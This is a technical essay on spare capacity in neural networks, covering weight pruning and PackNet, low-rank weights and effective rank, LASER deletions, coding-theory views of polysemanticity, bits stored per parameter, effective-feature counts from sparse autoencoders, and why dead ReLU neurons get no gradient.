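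| Car models | 56.4% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flower species | 20.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |

The removable weights were clearly usable in VGG-16, which is known for its redundancy, and similar experiments succeeded in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which are more compact image classifiers. But the number of free weights was limited and fell with each added task. When Mallya and Lazebnik initially deleted only half of VGG-16's weights, 67 million were free for the first new task, 50 million for the next and 37 million for the last. The error in recognizing car models was 16.0% when they added that task first and 19.9% when they added it third.

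When learning a new task, the network could use the frozen weights from earlier tasks as well as the freed weights, but it could change only the freed ones. The experiment therefore does not measure how much a network could learn with the freed weights alone.

A more important limitation is that the network cannot perform all its tasks at once. A stored mask for each task determines which weights are active. Without the mask, the weights added for cars would alter the activations that the network needs for ImageNet. The tasks thus use different weights but many of the same neurons. Filling the spare weights with new tasks makes existing neurons serve more tasks, instead of separating features that already share a neuron.

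Mallya and Lazebnik also tried freeing whole filters instead of individual weights, so that the network could perform all its tasks at the same time. They could remove only about 4,000 of VGG-16's 12,416 filters without substantially reducing its accuracy on ImageNet, and 3,730 of those were in the fully connected layers near the output. When the network learned to identify car models using the freed filters, its error was 34.8%, compared with 14.0% using freed weights. VGG-16 therefore had far fewer spare units than the fraction of removable weights suggests, and almost none in the layers where they would have been most useful for the new tasks.

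Researchers still compare systems that learn one task after another with PackNet. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that PackNet's designer must know the number of tasks in advance to divide the weights between them. *PLATE* (2026) applies a related idea to whole neurons in pretrained models. It uses the weights to identify redundant neurons, then trains them on the new task while restricting changes to input directions that matter little to the original model. The paper also shows that any method that protects old abilities only approximately can cause some forgetting in the worst case. Retraining a neuron that looks redundant may therefore still damage an ability the model already had.

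## Low-rank weights and unused directions

A layer can have an unused direction even if every neuron is active and no weight is zero. Suppose that a layer of three neurons represents three features along these directions, each divided by √6 to give it a length of 1:

(2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1), (−1, −1, 2)

Each of the layer's three neurons responds to all three features. But the entries of each feature's direction add up to zero, so the three directions, which are 120° apart, lie in one plane, and the activations never vary along (1, 1, 1). The layer has enough dimensions to keep the features perpendicular, yet they share two and leave the third unused. Counting dead neurons or removable weights would miss this kind of spare capacity, so researchers measure it with singular values.

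### How many directions a weight table uses

Any table of weights W is a sum of simple components:

W = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …

Component k multiplies the input's projection onto direction v_k by the singular value σ_k and outputs the result along direction u_k. The directions v_k are perpendicular to one another, as are the directions u_k. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values, which is also the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The three features above give singular values of 1.22, 1.22 and 0, so the rank is 2.

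Trained weights rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so their rank is usually as high as the size of the table allows. Effective rank instead counts the directions that a table uses to a significant degree, and there are several formulas for it. Take a table with singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 16, so their shares p_k are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. A widely used formula takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

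exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k) = e^1.30 ≈ 3.7

Five equal singular values would give 5, and a single dominant one would give about 1. Another formula, the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares, gives 256/86, or about 3.0.

| Measure | Directions used | Directions apparently unused |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 0.1% of the largest | 5 | 0 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| (Sum)² / (sum of squares) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
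| The same formula, applied to the squared singular values | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The same five numbers can therefore suggest no slack at all or slack in most of the table.

Low rank can also follow from a network's dimensions. Each MLP in BERT-base has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' total inputs can vary in at most a quarter of the available directions, regardless of training. The activation function can then spread the activations over more directions.

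### Why training favors low rank

Depth is one cause. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, drew thousands of random sets of weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers. For each network, they computed the effective rank of the table of similarities between its activations on 256 random inputs. (They report the entropy without the exponential, so their figure for the example above would be 1.3.) Deeper networks had lower effective ranks before any training. After training, all the networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but the deeper ones still had lower effective ranks.

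The reason is easiest to see in a network without activation functions, where the layers multiply into a single matrix. If every layer has singular values 2 and 1 along the same directions, one layer has an effective rank of 1.9, while the product of four layers has singular values 16 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.25. In layers with random weights, the directions don't line up exactly, but multiplying the layers still tends to spread the singular values apart.

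Huh and colleagues conjecture that low-rank solutions take up a larger share of all possible weight settings as depth increases. In support of this, they found the same bias toward low-rank solutions with other training methods, including random search. Because of this bias, their deep networks were poor at learning high-rank linear functions that shallow networks fitted exactly.

Gradient descent can also bias a network toward low-rank weights. According to the review of earlier results in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), linear networks that start from small enough weights learn greedily, finding low-rank solutions first. Suppose a network with two linear layers has to learn a component of strength τ and has so far learned strength s. If the two layers have equal weights, s grows at the rate 2s(τ − s). If s starts at 0.001, a component with τ = 8 reaches half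 its final strength at time 0.56, and one with τ = 1 at time 3.5. If training stops between those times, the network has learned only the stronger component.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, pushes in the same direction. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derived a limit on rank from this shrinking. In an ordinary layer, the gradient from one training example has rank 1, because it is the product of one input and one error signal. An update from a batch of B examples therefore has a rank of at most B. With learning rate μ and decay strength λ, the weights after n further steps are

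W_T = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} + (a table of rank at most nB)

The old weights fade exponentially, so recent updates make up most of the table. If the size of the weights has settled, W divided by its size ends up within ε of a table whose rank is at most

B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

The layer's width does not appear in this limit, so widening a layer far enough must leave some of its directions almost unused. In practice, the limit is often too loose to matter. One of their experiments used layers 10,000 neurons wide, with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11,200, which is more than the width. For a language model that processes a million tokens per step, the limit is far higher.

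The experiments are more informative than the limit. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, and found that its weight matrices had lower rank with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, as the formula predicts. Low rank affected accuracy on new images only marginally.

Depth and weight decay reinforce each other. If L linear layers multiply into a table with singular values σ_k, the smallest possible sum of their squared weights is

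L Σ_k σ_k^(2/L)

With two layers, a component of strength 8 adds eight times as much to the weight decay penalty as one of strength 1, but with 20 layers it adds only 1.23 times as much, so the penalty depends mostly on the number of components. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) uses this to explain why neural collapse is not the best solution for a deep classifier under weight decay. Neural collapse, which theorists had expected to be optimal, gives each of the K classes a separate, evenly spaced direction. The paper constructs a better solution, in which the intermediate layers have a rank of only about √K, ignoring constants.

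### Small components that carry information

A small singular value suggests that the network hardly needs the corresponding direction. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, tested this by deleting components with small singular values from trained language models, without retraining them. Their method, LASER, keeps a chosen fraction of the components of one weight matrix, starting with the largest, and deletes the rest. For each task, they searched over the MLP matrices in every layer and over fractions from 1% to 90%, chose the best setting on a fifth of the questions, and tested it on the rest.

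| Task | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia (CounterFact) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Questions with longer answers (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

For the facts from Wikipedia, the best setting in GPT-J kept 1% of the components in one table of the last layer, or about 40 of 4,096. Judged by effective rank, many of the deleted components were in use, because the effective rank of the tables that benefited was much higher than the number of components LASER kept. The deletions also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

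Sharma and colleagues then kept only the small components instead. On questions that LASER had corrected, the model answered with common words such as "of", or with a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. Most of the corrected facts appeared rarely in the training text. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these tables store several conflicting answers that combine into a generic one, which would mean that the tables had little unused space.

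Later work supports the view that the deleted components held something the model had learned. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in". LASER reduced the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. "The" was an acceptable next word, since the intact model went on to write that Madrid is located in the north of Spain. The deleted components encoded the fact that "the" often follows "in" in English.

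Chen and colleagues also proved that such a pattern can end up in the smallest component. In their model, a single table must learn the right answer to each of two inputs, but a fixed share α of the training answers (between 20% and 40%) is the same generic word. The fully trained table predicts the generic word with probability α, matching its frequency in the training data. When only the largest component is kept, the table almost always gives the right answer. The smaller component therefore lowers the training loss, even though deleting it improves the answers.

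Whether deletion helps depends on how the model is tested. On school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that LASER raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 percentage points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight.

As with single weights, a component with a small singular value can have a large effect if the input is large in that direction. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) used training to choose which components of Llama 2 7B to keep. Under the strongest compression tested, this worked better on every task than keeping those with the largest singular values. The method compressed the early layers and some of the attention matrices the most. It left the MLP matrices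 largely uncompressed in all the models studied, which suggests that they have few spare directions.

### Why low rank forces features to overlap

Some networks have directions that their weights hardly use, so a wide layer does not always have spare capacity. The rank of W, not the width m, sets the limit that Scherlis and colleagues proved on the total capacity of the features. If the weights use r directions to represent n features, and r is less than n, the features cannot each have a full dimension, even if m is far larger than n.

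One can also calculate how much they must overlap. Suppose that every feature direction has length 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀW then add up to n, and at most r of them are above zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those r are equal, which makes it n²/r. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries of WᵀW, of which the diagonal contributes n. The squared overlaps between different features, counting each pair in both orders, therefore add up to at least

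n²/r − n = n(n − r)/r

Shi and colleagues give this limit with m in place of r, but the proof depends only on the rank. The three features at the start of this section reach the limit. With n = 3 and r = 2, it is 1.5, which is also the sum of the squares of their six overlaps of −1/2. Each feature has 2/3 of a dimension, for a total of two.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 100 features, but its weights use only 40 directions. This low rank leaves 960 directions unused and also forces the features to share the other 40. Each feature therefore has at most 0.4 of a dimension on average, and the typical overlap between features is at least 0.12. Doubling the layer's width would change neither bound if the rank stayed at 40.

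The pure capacity explanation fails for this layer if it refers to the available dimensions, since there are ten for every feature. It holds if it refers to the dimensions in use, but only as a matter of arithmetic. An informative explanation has to say why r is small, and different causes have different implications:

- **The task may need no more directions.** If exactly one of three features is present in every input, two dimensions are enough to tell them apart. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that weight decay in networks of suitable depth can lead them to learn a function of about the same rank as the true one. In such cases, the unused directions would not improve the network's predictions.
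- **Using more directions may cost too much.** In the classifier with rank √K, separate directions would require larger weights. The scarce resource is then the total size of the weights, so this is a capacity explanation, but width is not the capacity in question.
- **Training may have stopped early.** A network that learns strong components first can still have room for weak ones that would lower its loss. Of these three causes, this is the only one that leaves usable capacity idle.

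The task affects the rank of the activations in at least one trained network. *LASER* (2026), a paper on an unrelated method with the same name, reports that in a network that finds paths through small mazes, the 3,072 MLP activations fit into 128 directions with no significant loss of performance. But the network's 512-dimensional hidden state needed nearly all its dimensions. *LASER* attributes the low rank partly to the uniformity of the task, which has only five kinds of token, and predicts a higher rank on more varied problems.

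The limit on overlap uses the exact rank, but experiments usually report an effective rank, which can have different consequences. For example, if two features have directions (0.707, 0.071) and (0.707, −0.071), the singular values are 1 and 0.1, so the rank is 2 but the effective rank is only about 1.4. By the usual formula, each feature has a capacity of 0.51, as if the two shared a single dimension. A later layer with its own reading weights can still separate them exactly, but the variance from noise is about 25 times as large as with perpendicular directions of the same length. Scherlis and colleagues also define an alternative capacity that always adds up to the exact rank, and by this measure each feature has a full dimension. A low effective rank therefore forces features to interfere only if there is enough noise to hide the small differences between them, or if the network cannot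 learn the large reading weights needed to separate them.

### Weight decay as a control on superposition

Weight decay can also reduce sharing by removing features altogether. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. In one set of runs, the frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i, so the most common feature occurred 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

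They varied the decay strength γ from −1 to 1. A positive γ shrinks every feature's vector at each step. A negative γ pulls each vector's length towards 1, which encourages the network to represent every feature. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2.

With strong weight decay, the networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the common ones, with little superposition. With weak or negative decay, they represented nearly all 1,000 features along overlapping directions. This pattern held at every width and for several distributions of feature frequency. A likely reason is that representing a rare feature hardly reduces the average loss, while decay shrinks its vector as fast as any other.

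Two networks with the same width, features and data can therefore have very different amounts of superposition. The amount depends on both weight decay and the shortage of dimensions. Guo and colleagues found that width still matters in the same kind of network.

In Liu and colleagues' results, "weak decay" includes negative decay, which developers do not normally use. They also found strong superposition in the output weights of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, counting each token in the vocabulary as a feature. These models did not need negative decay to develop it. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be the loss function of language models, which can favor giving even unimportant tokens a vector that points away from the others.

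These results seem to conflict with the ones on rank, where weight decay leads to more sharing, because decay can reduce both the number of directions in use and the number of represented features. Features must overlap only if there are more of them than directions. The classifier with K classes cannot drop a class without misclassifying its images, so a lower rank forces the classes to overlap. The toy autoencoder can do without the rare features, and dropping them leaves fewer to overlap. The relationships between features also matter. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Prieto and others in which weight decay arranges correlated features in clusters and cycles.

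Every network in Liu and colleagues' experiments has far more features than dimensions, so the experiments cannot show what weight decay does in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. The argument from spare capacity depends on what happens in such a layer. One could test this by training the same autoencoder with more dimensions than features at several decay strengths, and recording the rank of the weights and the number of represented features.

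## Whether unused parts of a network are usable capacity

Dead neurons, removable weights and near-empty directions all suggest that a network has spare capacity. A defender of the capacity explanation can reply that these measurements overstate how much more the network could hold. On this view, the relevant limit is effective capacity, which is how much a particular network can represent or compute given how it was trained and on what data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Arpit and others, which treated capacity as a property of a model together with its training procedure. If effective capacity is too small, features may have to share units even in a network with many idle parts.

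### Idle neurons in other layers

The simplest reason to doubt that dead neurons are usable capacity is their location. In OPT-66B, they are all in the first half of the network, so they cannot help compute a feature that depends on the results of later layers. They also do not widen the residual stream, which has 9,216 dimensions, compared with 36,864 neurons in each MLP. Even where 70% of an MLP's neurons are dead, about 11,000 are still active, which is more than the number of dimensions in the stream. The stream could therefore have too few dimensions for the features this layer adds to it, and reviving the dead neurons would not add more.

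Because of their location, dead neurons therefore don't count against the capacity explanation for sharing in the stream or in later layers. This argument doesn't apply when dead and shared neurons are in the same layer. A dead neuron there reads from and writes to the same stream as its neighbors, so its position does not stop it from taking over one of their features.

### Removable and duplicate units

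Active neurons can be superfluous too. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) call a unit frivolous if a narrower network could compute nearly the same function without it. A frivolous unit can be prunable, meaning that removing it hardly changes the output. It can also be redundant, meaning that its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer.

A unit can be redundant without being prunable. For example, if a unit has activation u and an output weight of 1, a wider network could replace it with two copies whose output weights are 5 and −4, and the total would still be 5u − 4u = u. Each copy is redundant, but removing one changes the total to −4u or 5u. If the weights were 1 and 0 instead, the second copy would be both redundant and prunable.

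Casper and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier at widths from a quarter to four times the standard width. To measure prunability, they switched off random sets of units and estimated how many a network could lose before 20% of its answers changed. To measure redundancy, they counted the perpendicular directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in a layer's activations, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant.

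In all but two cases, doubling the width more than doubled the number of frivolous units. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on the trend. Changing the variance of the starting weights had a larger effect, because it changed the balance between prunable and redundant units. Counting only one type could therefore give very different estimates of the number of frivolous units in networks that differ only in that variance.

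These results show that a layer uses less than its nominal width, but wider layers also had more useful units. For example, suppose that 30 of a layer's 100 units are frivolous, and that doubling the width multiplies their number by 2.5. Frivolous units then increase from 30 to 75 and useful ones from 70 to 125, so the layer gains more useful units than frivolous ones even though the frivolous share rises.

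The results also leave open whether a network could use its frivolous units for something else. The number of frivolous units grew with width even in networks that had to memorise random labels, but networks of standard width already fitted at least 99% of those labels, so wider ones had little left to learn. The prunability threshold does favour the reply, because if removing a set of units changes a fifth of a network's answers, some of those units were useful.

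If extra width let features occupy separate units, units in wide networks might also be easier to interpret. Casper and colleagues generated images that strongly activate individual units and used the images' smoothness as a rough measure of interpretability. Narrow and wide networks differed on this measure, but neither was consistently better across layers. Smoothness is only indirect evidence about whether features share units, since a unit that responds to two unrelated features can still produce a smooth image.

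### Spare neurons as protection against noise

Redundant neurons can protect a network against noise. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) compare a layer to a noisy communication channel, with dropout as their main example of noise. Engineers protect messages on such channels with error-correcting codes, which spread each piece of information over several symbols.

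A small example shows why this can produce polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer stores two values, a and b, and dropout switches off each neuron with 20% probability. Assume the next layer's computation can depend on which neurons are off.

| Neurons | What they store | Chance of recovering both values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, b | 64.0% |
| 3 | a, a, b | 76.8% |
| 3 | a, b, a + b | 89.6% |
| 4 | a, a, b, b | 92.2% |

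When three neurons encode a, b and a + b, any two of them are enough to recover a and b. Any one neuron is therefore removable, and the three activations vary in only two directions. Tests for slack would detect a spare neuron and an empty direction. But using the third neuron for a new feature would reduce the chance of recovering a and b to 64%.

This example contradicts the pure capacity explanation as worded, because two features share a neuron in a layer with three neurons. It supports a broader capacity explanation that counts protection as part of what neurons must provide. By that measure, neurons are scarce in this layer, because a layer needs a fourth neuron to get similar protection without sharing.

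Error correction matters more in deeper networks. If dropout switches off a share D of the neurons in each of L layers, a code without redundancy transmits about C(1 − D)^L, where C is the amount it could transmit without noise. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that a code with error correction can transmit about C(1 − D) through any number of layers. With D = 0.2 and ten layers, the code with error correction can transmit about 80% of C, compared with about 11% for the code without redundancy.

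They tested the idea on networks trained to reproduce images, with dropout rates of up to 80%. For each layer, they ranked perpendicular directions by how much the activations vary along them. The variation generally fell off faster at higher dropout rates, as one would expect from a more redundant code, but they did not identify the code. A fast fall-off also means a low effective rank, so this measurement alone cannot distinguish unused directions from directions given up for protection against dropout.

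This reason is weaker for language models. In the language model that Marshall and Kirchner examined, the variation fell off slowly at every depth, which suggests little redundancy of this kind. Language models can also train without dropout. For instance, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) disabled it in *Physics of Language Models* because earlier work had found that disabling it improves performance.

### Storing features and computing them

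A layer can have room to store more features but too few neurons to compute them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that storing n features takes about log n dimensions, while computing them takes at least about √(n log n) neurons in certain families of tasks.

The lower bound comes from counting tasks. Suppose each output is an AND of two inputs, and one network design must be able to produce any list of n such outputs by changing only its weights. The same n outputs can appear in n! orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n!) bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million outputs. Two m × m layers of eight-bit weights hold 16m² bits, so the network needs at least 1,075 neurons per layer.

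The bound on neurons holds under these conditions:

- The inputs are on or off, and few are on at once. The proof needs only two.
- Each output has a fixed place in the list. If the order does not matter, the known lower bound is weaker.
- The number of layers and the number of bits per weight stay fixed as n grows.
- The same design must handle the whole family of tasks, not just one of them.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the bound, with about √n log n neurons when at most two inputs are on. In one part of the construction, each AND has its own random set of neurons. Each of its two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1, so after the ReLU the neurons are on only if both inputs are. The sets overlap, so one neuron can help compute many ANDs. They report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient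 descent.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from the gap that models probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. This is a good reason not to treat near-empty directions as room for more features, since a network must compute a feature before it can store it. But it does not explain dead neurons. If an MLP is short of neurons for computing features, as the bound implies, it is puzzling that thousands of them do nothing.

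A network with too few neurons for its computations does not always share them among features either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error as the loss, the network computed the ReLU for half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed the ReLU for all of them. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features.

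### Bits stored per parameter

Some researchers measure capacity by how much information a trained model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies with randomly chosen details such as birth dates, birthplaces, universities and employers. Each person adds about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. How much a model stored per parameter depended on how often each fact appeared in training, which they call the number of exposures.

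| Training and storage | Peak bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| 100 exposures | About 1 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then rounded to 8 bits | About 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then rounded to 4 bits | About 0.7 |

The amount of useful knowledge the models stored also depended on the rest of the training data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, they stored 20 times less after 100 exposures than they did without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures with junk, they stored 1.3 times less than after 100 exposures without it. Marking the useful text with a special token cut the reduction at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. Each comparison used the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone does not determine how much a model stores.

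These results support the claim that effective capacity depends on training, but they also reveal a weakness in the reply. A model that stores one bit per parameter after 100 exposures could store two after 1,000, so it had unused room even if its effective capacity after 100 exposures was one bit per parameter.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random data, which contain no patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down the sequences with the help of the trained model's predictions. The saving is the amount that the model has stored:

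stored bits = 704 × (number of sequences) − (bits still needed)

They trained each model on larger and larger datasets until this number stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Capacity averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter across models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this estimate with Allen-Zhu and Li's into a range of two to four bits per parameter.

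A comparison by Morris and colleagues strongly supports the claim that a network's nominal capacity overstates its usable capacity. They trained the same models with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Doubling the bits in each parameter raised the average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Training stored no data in most of the added bits.

But a low reading can have other causes, such as training data with too little information to fill the model. Ten thousand of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contain about 615,000 bits, including the names. A model with 100 million parameters that learned them all perfectly would store only 0.006 bits per parameter, although it could hold far more.

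Short training can also produce low readings. Morris and colleagues found that one model stored only a little over half as much from their largest dataset as from most of the smaller ones, and they expected the figure to rise with more training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. For several models, the reading on the largest dataset was zero. The adapters had learned the general statistics of the random tokens, but within the 16,000 training steps no sequence passed the threshold at which the method starts to count stored bits.

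### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to measure how crowded a layer is. They train an SAE on the layer's activations and add up each latent's activation over a large sample. If p_i is latent i's share of the total, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

This is the formula for effective rank, with latents in place of singular values. For example, four latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 give F = 3.4. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. They divide F by the actual number of neurons, m, and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. If the layer in the example has two neurons, F/m = 1.7.

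That interpretation can fail when some features are much more active than others. Suppose a layer of five neurons represents ten features, one with 91% of the total activation and nine with 1% each. F is then 1.6, and F/m is 0.33. But ten features cannot all be perpendicular in five dimensions, so a ratio below 1 does not rule out overlap.

The ratio also depends on the SAE's settings. Bereska and colleagues varied the number of latents for a small network that computes parities. With a weak penalty on latent activations, F kept growing as they added latents, because the SAE split single features into several latents. With a stronger penalty F levelled off, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. They therefore recommend comparing networks measured with the same SAE settings, rather than reading F as a literal count. On toy models with known features, F had a correlation of 0.94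 with the value computed directly from the weights.

Rotating the feature directions can make neurons polysemantic while the directions stay perpendicular to each other. An SAE that finds the features will find the same latents, only rotated, so F/m does not change. F/m is therefore evidence about crowding, but not about how many features each neuron responds to.

This distinction helps explain the dropout results of Bereska and colleagues, who trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on parity tasks, with dropout rates of up to 90%. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that the networks spread each feature over more neurons to protect it from dropout, which left room for fewer features. If so, dropout makes neurons more polysemantic while reducing F/m. But accuracy also fell, so some of the lost features may have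 served parts of the task that the networks no longer performed.

In transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, the number of effective features, F, stayed at or below the number of dimensions, m. Reversal needed about 12 effective features and sorting about 10. In one reversal network with a 45-dimensional residual stream, F/m was about 0.3. As Bereska and colleagues compressed the stream, the ratio rose towards 1. Further compression reduced F along with m, and performance eventually collapsed. They attribute this limit on F to a lack of sparsity, since these tasks use most features on every input. The result fits the capacity trade-off, which predicts that features that are often active together will not share dimensions even when dimensions are scarce.

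The results were very different in Pythia-70M. About 21,000 latents were active in one early MLP, but F was 5,600 because the formula gives little weight to rarely active latents. Elsewhere the paper gives a peak of 10,000 for the same layer, or 20 times the number of neurons. The MLP has 2,048 neurons, so that ratio matches the 512 dimensions of its output instead. The lowest of these counts, 5,600, exceeds both 512 and 2,048. If it is even roughly right, this layer is far too small to give each feature its own neuron, and using any idle neurons would not change that.

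### When the reply becomes circular

F describes what a network represents, not what it could represent. Bereska and colleagues also measured F while a network learned addition modulo 53. F dropped sharply when the network began to solve problems it had not seen in training, although the network's width never changed. If F were the network's effective capacity, that capacity would have shrunk just as the network mastered the task.

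The reply is empty if effective capacity means whatever the network used, because every network then uses all of it by definition and no evidence could count against the capacity explanation. In Lecomte and colleagues' networks with 256 features and 4,096 neurons, an average of four neurons have two features each and 3,844 have none, so the features occupy 252 neurons. A defender could call 252 the effective capacity and conclude that the network was four neurons short, but this number comes from counting the shared neurons, so it cannot explain why they are shared. The same network's capacity would also vary with its starting weights, since the features might occupy 250 neurons in one run and 256 in another.

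Readers could make the same mistake about the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues. Their networks of 1,024 neurons mostly separated the features at high learning rates and mixed them at low ones, with the same loss. The claim that a low learning rate reduces effective capacity would explain this difference only if another measurement also found less capacity at low learning rates. For instance, networks trained at low rates might be able to learn fewer features before their loss rises.

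### What an independent measurement needs

A useful measurement of effective capacity must not depend on how much sharing the network shows or how much it happens to represent. Morris and colleagues' method meets this condition because they load a model with data until it can store no more. Suppose their 25.1-million-bit model has to learn only 10,000 random sequences, which contain about 7 million bits. Training can demonstrably use the other 18 million, so a shortage of bits could not explain any sharing in the model.

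Measuring capacity independently also makes predictions possible. Morris and colleagues used the capacity they had measured with random data to study models trained on ordinary text. Once a dataset contained more information than a model could store, the model memorised less about individual passages and generalised better. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples. The change could have come at some other dataset size, which would have counted against this explanation. However, they measured whole models in bits, which doesn't show whether a particular layer has enough neurons or dimensions to separate its features.

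The measurement must therefore cover the same resource, in the same layer, as the sharing. The sequence tasks come closer to this, because Bereska and colleagues narrowed the stream until the network failed. This shows how many dimensions the task needs, but not how many more features the original 45 dimensions could have held. Finding that out would require adding features until the loss rises, using the original training procedure and training until more steps make no difference.

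For a layer with both idle and shared neurons, researchers could add new features to the training data while continuing to train on the old ones. If the idle neurons learn the new features without degrading the old ones, the layer had usable capacity. If the network fails to learn the new features even after long training, or loses old ones, that is evidence that the idle neurons were not usable capacity, which helps defend the capacity explanation. Mallya and Lazebnik's PackNet resembles this test, but it used a stored mask to keep its tasks apart, and the VGG-16 network it was tested on had few whole filters to spare.

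### Extra demands on wide and narrow networks

Adversarial training, which uses inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, is a rough test of this kind because the network has to learn more than the original task requires. Bereska and colleagues applied it to image classifiers of different widths and measured how the number of effective features changed.

The effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on the network's width. Among networks with a single hidden layer trained on handwritten digits, those with 8 neurons lost features even when distinguishing only two digits, while those with 512 gained features even when distinguishing all ten. In ResNet-18, adversarial training barely changed the count at a quarter of the standard width and increased it strongly at double the width. At standard width, the count fell by up to half in early layers and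 rose as much as fourfold in deep ones. Harder tasks shifted the balance towards losing features.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features when they have spare capacity and drop them when they do not. If so, the reply is wrong about the wide networks, which had room that training could use once the task required it, though it may be right about the narrow ones. The evidence is indirect, because F also rises when existing latents become more equally active, even if no feature is added. The results are also changes relative to ordinary training, so they do not show whether features in the wide networks already overlapped while this room was free.

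## Whether training can reach unused neurons

A second reply is that idle neurons are usable capacity in principle, because some setting of the weights would use them to separate the shared features, but gradient descent may be unable to find that setting from a random start. If so, a layer could have thousands of spare neurons while its features still share the others.

### Why a dead neuron receives no gradient

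Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a. On input x, it adds a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the network's output. Let e be the rate at which the loss changes with that output. Let s be the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if the total w·x + b is positive and 0 if it is negative. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂w = e·a·s·x

∂L/∂b = e·a·s

∂L/∂a = e·ReLU(w·x + b)

If the total is negative, s and the ReLU are both zero, so all three gradients are zero however large the error is. A neuron whose total is negative on every training input therefore receives no gradient, even if using it would improve the network's performance. Weight decay still shrinks its weights, but if the bias shrinks in the same proportion, the total stays negative.

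Changes in earlier layers can revive a dead neuron. With w = (1, −2) and b = −1, the input (2, 1) gives a total of −1. If training changes an earlier layer so that the same example arrives as (2.5, 0.5), the total becomes 0.5 and the gradient returns. In a transformer, the input to every MLP depends on other trainable parts, so a dead neuron there can revive. In a network with a single hidden layer, a dead neuron stays dead because its inputs are the data, which training does not change.

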